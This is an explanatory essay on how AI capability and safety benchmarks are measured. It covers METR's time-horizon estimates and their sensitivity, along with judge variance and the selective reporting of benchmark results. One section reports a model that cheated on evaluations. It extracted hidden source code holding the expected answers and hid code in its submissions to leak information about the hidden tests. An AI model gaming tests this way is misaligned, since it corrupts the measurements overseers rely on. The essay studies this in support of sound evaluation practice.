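METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. One of the original paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that improving on tasks a model completes only 20% of the time can lower its 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

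A model with a 50% success rate at some task length can still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

To fit the curve, METR looks for the values of h and β that maximise

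Σ wₜ [Sₜ log pₜ + (1 − Sₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

where Sₜ is the model's observed success rate on task t and pₜ is the rate the curve predicts. The weight wₜ is 1/√n for a task in a family of n similar tasks. The suite has about 80 families of between 1 and 20 tasks. A family of 16 tasks gets a total weight of 16 × 1/4 = 4, so it counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, where equal weights would make it count 16 times as much. METR found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10%.

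METR computes the confidence interval with a three-level bootstrap, resampling the task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite and from luck in individual runs, but not from the choice of a logistic curve or errors in the human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

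### Why the strongest models are the most sensitive

The upper end of that interval is far longer than any task in the suite, since none takes more than 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. A weaker model fails many of the longer tasks, which shows where its success rate drops below half, but for a model near the suite's limit, the estimate of that point depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve.

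An invented example shows how much the slope can matter. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of 4-hour tasks and the suite has few longer tasks. A curve through this point crosses 50% at 9.3 hours if its slope is 1, but at 16.4 hours if its slope is 0.6. The 80% horizon moves the other way, from 2.3 hours to 1.6. Only results on much longer tasks could distinguish the two curves.

With few such tasks, results on very easy ones strongly influence the slope. In the table above, the chance of failing a 1-minute task is about 1.9% with the shallow curve and 0.14% with the steep one. A single failure is therefore about 14 times as probable under the shallow curve, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. METR tested this by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results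 were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

METR's mistake also acted through the slope. Until 3 March 2026, its software maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The last term is a *regularization* penalty, a common device to prevent extreme estimates, and here it made every curve too shallow. Removing its effect lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For weak models the error ran in the opposite direction. Most of the suite is longer than their horizon, so a shallower curve tends to cross 50% earlier. The penalty had therefore made the difference between old and new models look too large.

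### Other curves, tasks and task lengths

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of relating task length to success. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task had some chance of failure. Another used a curve with thicker tails, which gives failures on easy tasks a higher probability. Others took a rolling average of success rates or fitted a flexible line without assuming a particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates varied about 1.5-fold at 50% success and 2-fold at 80%. Most alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

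METR compared the curves by cross-validation. It left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well the curve predicted the omitted results, then repeated this for every family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best on both measures of error, although several others were close. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. That is a good reason to prefer the shared slope, which implies a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6. But cross-validation tests predictions only on tasks in the suite, so it can't show which curve is right for tasks of 40 or 60 hours.

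The choice of tasks had a larger effect on this model. About 15% of the suite is public, and a developer could in principle have trained on it. When only the private tasks were counted, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models it changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Most of the drop came from RE-Bench, which is entirely public. On four of its five tasks, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% with Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% with Opus 4.6.

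Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR considers the scores legitimate. If they are, the change of nearly five hours mainly shows how few tasks determine the figure at this length.

The human times are uncertain too. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates the time. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many overestimates, because a large upward error can place a task among them. This would exaggerate the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

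METR tried two corrections. The first counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, which METR takes as evidence that gross overestimates of the longest tasks are not the main cause of the high figures. But with the cap in place, no task counts as longer than 8 hours, so the exact value of any horizon above that is an extrapolation.

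The second correction, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. If doubling the noise variance multiplied the horizon by 1.56 on average, removing the noise would divide it by 1.56, a cut of 36%. METR obtained a cut of that size for Opus 4.6. The projection is very uncertain. In individual simulations, the same amount of extra noise raised the horizon by anywhere from zero to 150%, so METR can't rule out a true cut anywhere from zero to 60%.

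The table shows the main results for Opus 4.6. METR's percentage changes imply the figures marked "about".

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Current method | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8h 20m | about 1h 36m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 51m |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7h 38m | 1h 16m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5h 20m | 1h 1m |
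| The same, with a shared slope | 5h 36m | 1h 3m |

The effects of using private tasks and of correcting for noise overlap. Together, the two changes lower the horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, but if their effects were independent, they would lower it to about 4 hours 35 minutes. The choice of curve also matters less after the noise correction. With the full suite, METR reports four corrected 50% horizons, which range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes.

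METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside the published interval. This holds for the changes made one at a time, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so staying inside it is weak evidence that the result is robust. Two of the combined analyses, with private tasks, a noise correction and a different curve, give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the interval's lower end. Most of METR's alternatives also lower the 50% horizon, so the centre of the interval may be too high even if its width is about right. A specification curve would include every combination of these choices, but METR did not run them all.

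### The level and the trend

A horizon measures what one model can do now and also serves as a point on a trend. Errors affect these two uses differently. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 5 minutes to 320 minutes over 900 days, doubling six times, or once every 150 days. If METR had overstated the length of every task by a factor of two, the true rise would be from 2.5 to 160 minutes, which is still six doublings. If it had overstated only the long tasks by that factor, the true rise would be from 5 to 160 minutes, which is five doublings, or one every 180 days.

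The original paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In its sensitivity analysis, adding independent random errors to the human times had very little effect on the trend, according to the author's note for METR. The paper also found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The note argues that even errors that grow with task length would matter little, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error at the top would remove one doubling and lengthen the estimated doubling time by only about 8%.

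This argument is weaker for short periods. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, the estimated horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. Removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time by about 70%. According to the note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, raised a similar concern. Most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the measured speed-up in 2025.

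When METR updated its task suite in January 2026, it could directly test how the trend depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Almost all the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the trend became steeper because the estimates fell for early models and rose for later ones.

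The next table gives the doubling times. The last column shows how long it would take, at the new rate, for the time horizon to grow from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work.

| Models included | Old suite | January 2026 suite | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 2.7 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.8 years |
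| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

The first row is a weak test of the new tasks, because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other two rows, the new suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens it by about a third on either suite, so the choice of starting date matters more than the change of tasks. By comparison, halving every model's horizon would delay a forecast by one doubling time, between 89 and 196 days.

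METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect at the same time, which could explain part of the change. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, the two systems gave almost the same horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results and also found the trend more stable than the level. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone abandons after five hours may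 take longer than that to complete. Most of METR's own corrections lowered the 50% horizon instead. AI wrote nearly all the code for this analysis, so its exact figures need an independent check.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the trend itself. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, their faster times would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would actually be growing faster than METR estimates.

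Equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch could explain some of the rapid growth in horizons while models were crossing it, and the same growth in ability would lengthen horizons more slowly beyond it. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

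### Whether cheating counts as success

All these analyses start from a list of passes and failures, and deciding what to include in that list can matter more than any later step. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

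| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For Opus 4.6, the choice of curve changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

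Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a 20-hour task. It cheats in five, succeeds without cheating in two and fails without cheating in one. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops the cheating attempts, and 88% if cheating counts as success. For Sol, dropping the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, and long tasks determine a strong model's time horizon.

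None of the rules measures exactly what a safety evaluator wants to know. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with software or research skills that it didn't show. Leaving them out makes the remaining results too favourable if the model cheats most on tasks it can't solve.

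The standard rule also depends on catching the cheating. METR searches for suspicious runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the runs it flags. Any cheating they miss counts as a success. METR believes that the wording of the tasks and of the scaffold's prompts affects how often models cheat, so another evaluator could get a different result with the same model and rule. Fixing the tasks to block the exploits and rerunning the model would give better evidence than any scoring of the existing runs. METR had already revised or removed some easily exploited tasks in its January update.

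METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The safety conclusion therefore depended on the company's data rather than on which of the three horizons was chosen.

### Which tasks the horizon describes

Many critics object more to the tasks and the human testers than to the statistics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first criticism, noting that its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and don't involve working with other people. It says that its testers are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but that top engineers would be faster. People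 who already know a project would usually be faster too. These limitations affect the level of the horizon, but they affect the trend only if the bias differs between short and long tasks.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that even the strongest models have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can be trusted with 12-hour jobs. But the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the choice of curve than the 50% horizon, and METR says that it would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, to measure a 99% horizon. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

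METR responds to doubts about its modelling by arguing that the selection of tasks matters more. It estimates that the choice of tasks can change a time horizon by a factor of two in either direction, while fitting other reasonable curves lowers it by at most 35%. The March results mostly support this ranking, although correcting for noisy task lengths could change the horizon as much as the choice of tasks does.

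The bootstrap captures only part of the uncertainty about tasks. It resamples families already in the suite, so it shows how the result might change with another selection of the same kind, but not with work that the suite leaves out. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve operating a computer visually, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a difference far outside any interval in its main results.

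OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence from inside a company. The estimated success rate of agents working alone on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, released in February, implies about 70% on a 3-hour task. The models, tasks and definitions of success all differ, so the gap has no single cause, but the kind of work clearly matters. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A different mix of these tasks would therefore change the average even if the agents stayed the same.

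Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The OpenAI figures are good evidence against applying METR's horizon directly to a laboratory's daily work. They are weaker evidence about the trend, because they cover only a few months and OpenAI's researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

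In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, compared with 89 days for models since 2024 on the January suite. Because the tasks have changed, the difference between the two figures is not by itself evidence that progress has slowed.

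Results were much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To compute a horizon for these tasks, people would also have to decide what counts as success, a choice that METR's software tasks mostly don't require.

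## Using the results: where to spend effort, what to report, how selection misleads

Once evaluators know which choices move a score, they can average over the options for each choice, fix one option and explain why, or report the results for each option separately. The best treatment depends on the claim. For example, a judge's overall strictness affects whether a model reaches a pass mark but largely cancels out when models are compared. Evaluators should therefore write down the claim first, then list every adjustable step and the options a competent person could defend.

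A pilot shows which steps matter, but on safety benchmarks a random pilot of 30 responses, the minimum Messing recommends, can contain very few of the borderline responses that judges mainly disagree about. If 94% of responses are clearly safe, as in the AILuminate data, it contains only about two borderline ones. The evaluator can add responses on which two judges already disagree, then reduce their weight in the analysis to match their real frequency.

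The next step is to rank the choices by their effect on the final score. Suppose that in a pilot, the choice of judge contributes an estimated standard deviation of 4 points, the wording of the judge's prompt 2, the sample of items 2 and the target model's prompt template 1. If these sources are independent, their variances add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25, so the total standard deviation is 5 points. Averaging over four judges alone would lower it to 3.6, using four times as many items alone would lower it to 4.7, and averaging over four templates alone would lower it only to 4.9. The template is therefore worth a brief mention in the write-up but not extra spending.

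### Average, fix or report separately

The table applies the three treatments, and the removal of faulty options, to choices from earlier sections.

| Choice | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the judge's prompt, with the same rubric | average | no wording has a better claim than the others |
| Temperature | fix | the product runs at a known setting |
| Number of attempts per request | report separately | one attempt and a hundred describe different users |
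| System prompt on or off | report separately | customers may use the model either way |
| Prompt that omits the answer options by mistake | remove | it changes the task |

Averaging over options is wrong when they measure different things. Messing allows averaging over prompts only if they keep the same task, rubric and answer format, and treats a switch from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor. If one judge is much stricter than the rest on average, the evaluator should recalibrate or drop it, but if the judges disagree about particular responses, people should review those responses.

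Evaluators can fix a choice without using the same setting for every model. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It says that scoring rules and judges should always be the same for every model. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

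Averaging also leaves any bias that the judges share. If every judge overstates harm by b points, and the judges also differ independently with a standard deviation of s, the typical error of an average over M judges is

√(b² + s²/M)

If judges share a bias of b = 5 points and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of s = 6 points, the root-mean-square error of their average score is 7.8 points with one judge, 6.1 with three and 5.4 with nine. It never falls below 5 because averaging doesn't remove the shared bias. A 95% interval that accounts only for s would contain the true rate 87% of the time with one judge but only 29% of the time with nine, because adding judges narrows the interval around a biased estimate. Before paying for more judges, an evaluator should compare the existing ones with human labels.

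### What extra precision costs

In Messing's AILuminate analysis, using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design lowered it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Based on the variance components given earlier, spending the ninefold budget on new items instead, with one judge and one wording, would lower the standard error by about 8%. Messing compared 360 designs and found little gain beyond roughly 1,000 calls.

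Whether a ninefold cost matters depends on what the evaluator has to repeat. Messing's pilot on political slant cost about 0.4 cents per call. At that price, judging 141 responses costs about $0.56 with the smallest design, $5 with three judges and three wordings, and $67 with the full design. Judging responses to AILuminate's 24,000 prompts would cost roughly $95, $850 and $11,400. Few organisations that can afford to test a frontier model would find $850 a serious obstacle.

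Choices that change the target model's behaviour cost more to vary, because each option needs new responses. AISI's cyber tasks cost an average of $10 per run, so 100 runs cost $1,000, and repeating them under nine configurations costs $9,000 in total. It makes sense to vary the judge and the scoring rule on every stored response, and scaffolds and token limits on a subset of tasks.

### The gain from reporting the best result

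An evaluator who tries several configurations and publishes only the most favourable one gains points by luck. Suppose K configurations give independent, normally distributed scores with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. The expected gain over that mean is

gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a standard normal variable. The chance that all K values fall below z is Φ(z)ᴷ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. Differentiating gives the density of the highest value, and its mean is

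E[max] = ∫ z K φ(z) Φ(z)ᴷ⁻¹ dz

For K = 2 this is 1/√π, or 0.56. The table gives the gain for σ = 3 points. The last column shows the chance that the selected score beats the score of an equally good rival evaluated only once. That chance is K/(K + 1), because each of the K + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest.

| Configurations tried | E[max] | Gain | Chance of beating an equal rival |
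|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points | 91% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 6.0 points | 96% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points | 99% |

The first few attempts produce most of the gain, so selection doesn't require a large or deliberate search. When lower scores are better, as with harmful-response rates, the same formula gives the expected reduction.

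The gain is smaller if the scores are correlated, perhaps because they share items. A correlation of r multiplies the gain by √(1 − r), so with r = 0.5, ten configurations give 3.3 points instead of 4.6. Noise also adds less when choosing among different models, because part of the winner's lead is real. If the true scores of ten models have a standard deviation of 4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 5. The best result is then 7.7 points above average, and noise accounts for 9/25 of that lead, or 2.8 points.

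*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 private variants there before launching Llama 4 and published only the top score. Messing used 4,676 matches from the site to simulate how many rating points this selection could add. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 56-point lead means a 58% chance of winning a match.

| Who decides the matches | Gain from the best of 27, in these matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
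|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

Averaging over both judges and wordings cuts the gain by 43%, from 56 to 32 points, while averaging over either one alone leaves it at 46. In the last column, each model has as many votes as the median model had at launch. Luck in the sample of votes and matches mostly averages out there, but the noise from using a single judge and wording remains.

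The 56-point figure is for a hypothetical leaderboard with an automated judge and a median of only 163 matches per model. Humans voted on the Llama variants, so luck could probably have added closer to 10 points, if each variant received a typical number of votes. The simulation covers only luck. A developer that trains a model to please known judges could gain much more, and averaging over those judges would not prevent it.

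Deliberate searches can reverse a finding as well as shift a score. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who studied research that uses language models to label text. They found that a dishonest analyst could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt.

### Remedies for selective reporting

*Pre-registration* means committing to a configuration and an analysis before seeing results. The International Network calls this best practice, and recommends approving the experiments and draft reports before gaining access to the model. The timing matters because anyone can test a public model privately, pick the best configuration and then register it. Even an honest plan may leave some decisions open. Li and colleagues fixed their configurations and metrics in advance with a dated entry in a code repository, but they disclose that they chose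 their pass marks of 50% and 70%, and the comparisons to highlight, after seeing the results.

An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do has to try different prompts, so a plan can't specify them all in advance. The International Network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting results on the rest, though it notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. For a benchmark of 400 items, this might leave 100 for reporting, which at a 50% success rate would widen the 95% interval from about 5 points either way to about 10. Using separate items removes gains that came from luck on the tuning items, but not gains that came from the judge, because a judge that is lenient towards one prompt's style of answer will be lenient on new items too.

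Li and colleagues propose a *disclosure card* for benchmark studies, which lists an evaluation's settings in a standard form. If the card gives only the final configuration, readers still don't know K. The International Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and why. A reader who knows that K was 10 and σ was 3 points can subtract up to 4.6 points from the score, but has to trust that the list is complete.

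Readers of public benchmark results currently have to guess a lot. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, and one of the paper's checks removes 38 benchmarks because their reported scores came from conflicting protocols. When a score is missing, readers can't tell whether the developer hid a bad result or never ran the test.

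Releasing the judge's prompt lets others rescore the same responses, but it also lets developers tune their models to that prompt. MLCommons avoids this by keeping AILuminate's judges secret, but outsiders then can't check them fully. An exact rerun also requires a fixed version of the judge model. Messing notes that MT-Bench's code doesn't specify one, so the same model name can refer to different models over time.

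Evaluators can also publish the lowest and highest scores across the core options beside the headline score. This removes the benefit of picking the best configuration but gives developers a reason to manipulate the range. A developer with a poor result could add doubtful options until the range reached the pass mark, and one with a good result could leave out unfavorable options. The range also helps only if people see it. AILuminate's technical paper explains how to calculate upper and lower bounds from the judges' error rates, but its public leaderboard shows only a grade.

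An independent rerun with the original settings can catch bugs and misreported numbers, but it reproduces any bias in the pipeline. A rerun with the new evaluator's own settings tests whether the conclusion holds more widely, but a different result can be hard to interpret. For example, three software packages scored one model between 46.0% and 67.7% on TruthfulQA. The new evaluator should therefore reproduce the original result before changing the settings. Independent reruns, along with plans registered before access, offer the strongest protection against selection because neither relies on developers to report everything they tried.

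### When a pass mark falls inside the range

Suppose a regulator allows harmful responses to at most 15% of requests. In Zhang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7%, 9.3% and 20.5% under the three sets of judge wordings, so it would pass with the first two and fail with the third. It would also pass on the average of all three, which is 14.2%. But the third set seems to apply a stricter standard of harm than the first two. If the lenient and strict standards count equally, the average is (11.0 + 20.5)/2 = 15.8%, and the model fails. When each set counts equally instead, the verdict depends on how many lenient sets the study happened to include.

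SafetyRepro's pass/fail flip rate measures how often two evaluators would disagree in such a case, but it can't determine which verdict is right, and neither can testing more configurations. The regulator has to decide which standard of harm the limit refers to, and people have to label a sample of the responses whose scores change with the wording. The evaluator can then average over only the wordings that match the intended standard.

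Selection is especially harmful when a model's results are near a limit. Suppose the limit is 15%, and the model's average rate across acceptable configurations is 18%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. One randomly chosen configuration gives a result below the limit about 16% of the time. The lowest of ten independent results is below it 82% of the time. If the rules require each result to be an average over four independent configurations, the standard deviation falls to 1.5 points, and these chances fall to 2% and 21%.

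A safer rule has three outcomes. The model passes if the whole confidence interval is below the limit under every core option, fails if the whole interval is above it under every core option, and otherwise needs more testing. The regulator also has to decide whether the model can be released during that testing. Delaying release gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test, while allowing it lets the developer benefit from a noisy one.

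The share of configurations that pass is a poor substitute for this rule, because it depends on which ones the evaluator included.

### Official guidance and developer practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on running benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July document builds on this draft. It recommends checking judges against human labels, keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty, and suggests considering several judges or rubrics. It excludes tests of safeguards, including refusal tests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover benchmarks such as HarmBench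 and XSTest, or audits for blackmail or scheming.

A second NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. NIST tests its method, which can also estimate each question's difficulty, on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to Messing, the method separates variation between questions from variation within them, but doesn't separate out prompts or judges. Its intervals would therefore account better for variation in the questions, but not for the choices that mattered most in the AILuminate data.

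The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can choose other ways, and the Commission can start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026. Under Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter, model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result can be reproducible in the ordinary sense and still depend on an arbitrary choice, since anyone who repeats that choice will get the same result.

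According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's abilities and to match what potential attackers could do. For dangerous capabilities, this favours searching for the strongest configuration. A developer may prefer a low score on such a test, so the risk is that it will choose a weak scaffold or a small token budget.

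Appendix 3 also requires independent external evaluators. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on similar benchmark performance, so if the pipeline is noisy, a developer could use an unreliable comparison to avoid an independent check.

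By 2025, developers had begun to disclose some of these choices. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers records flexible token limits in cyber tests. It also records "pass@5" results in tests related to weapons of mass destruction, which count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

The error bars that developers publish may cover fewer sources of uncertainty than readers assume. Messing quotes OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, where OpenAI explains that it computes its intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem and warns that they can be too tight. These intervals show how much the score would change if OpenAI reran the same problems with the same settings. They don't include variation from the choice of problems, scaffold or judge.

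Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers 22,198 trials of 17 models with six scaffolds. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When the intervals also include variation from tasks and scaffolds, they separate none. How much a scaffold helps or hurts one model relative to the others varies with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If each model is run with only one scaffold, this variation alone gives the difference between two models a 95% margin of error of about 9.7 points.
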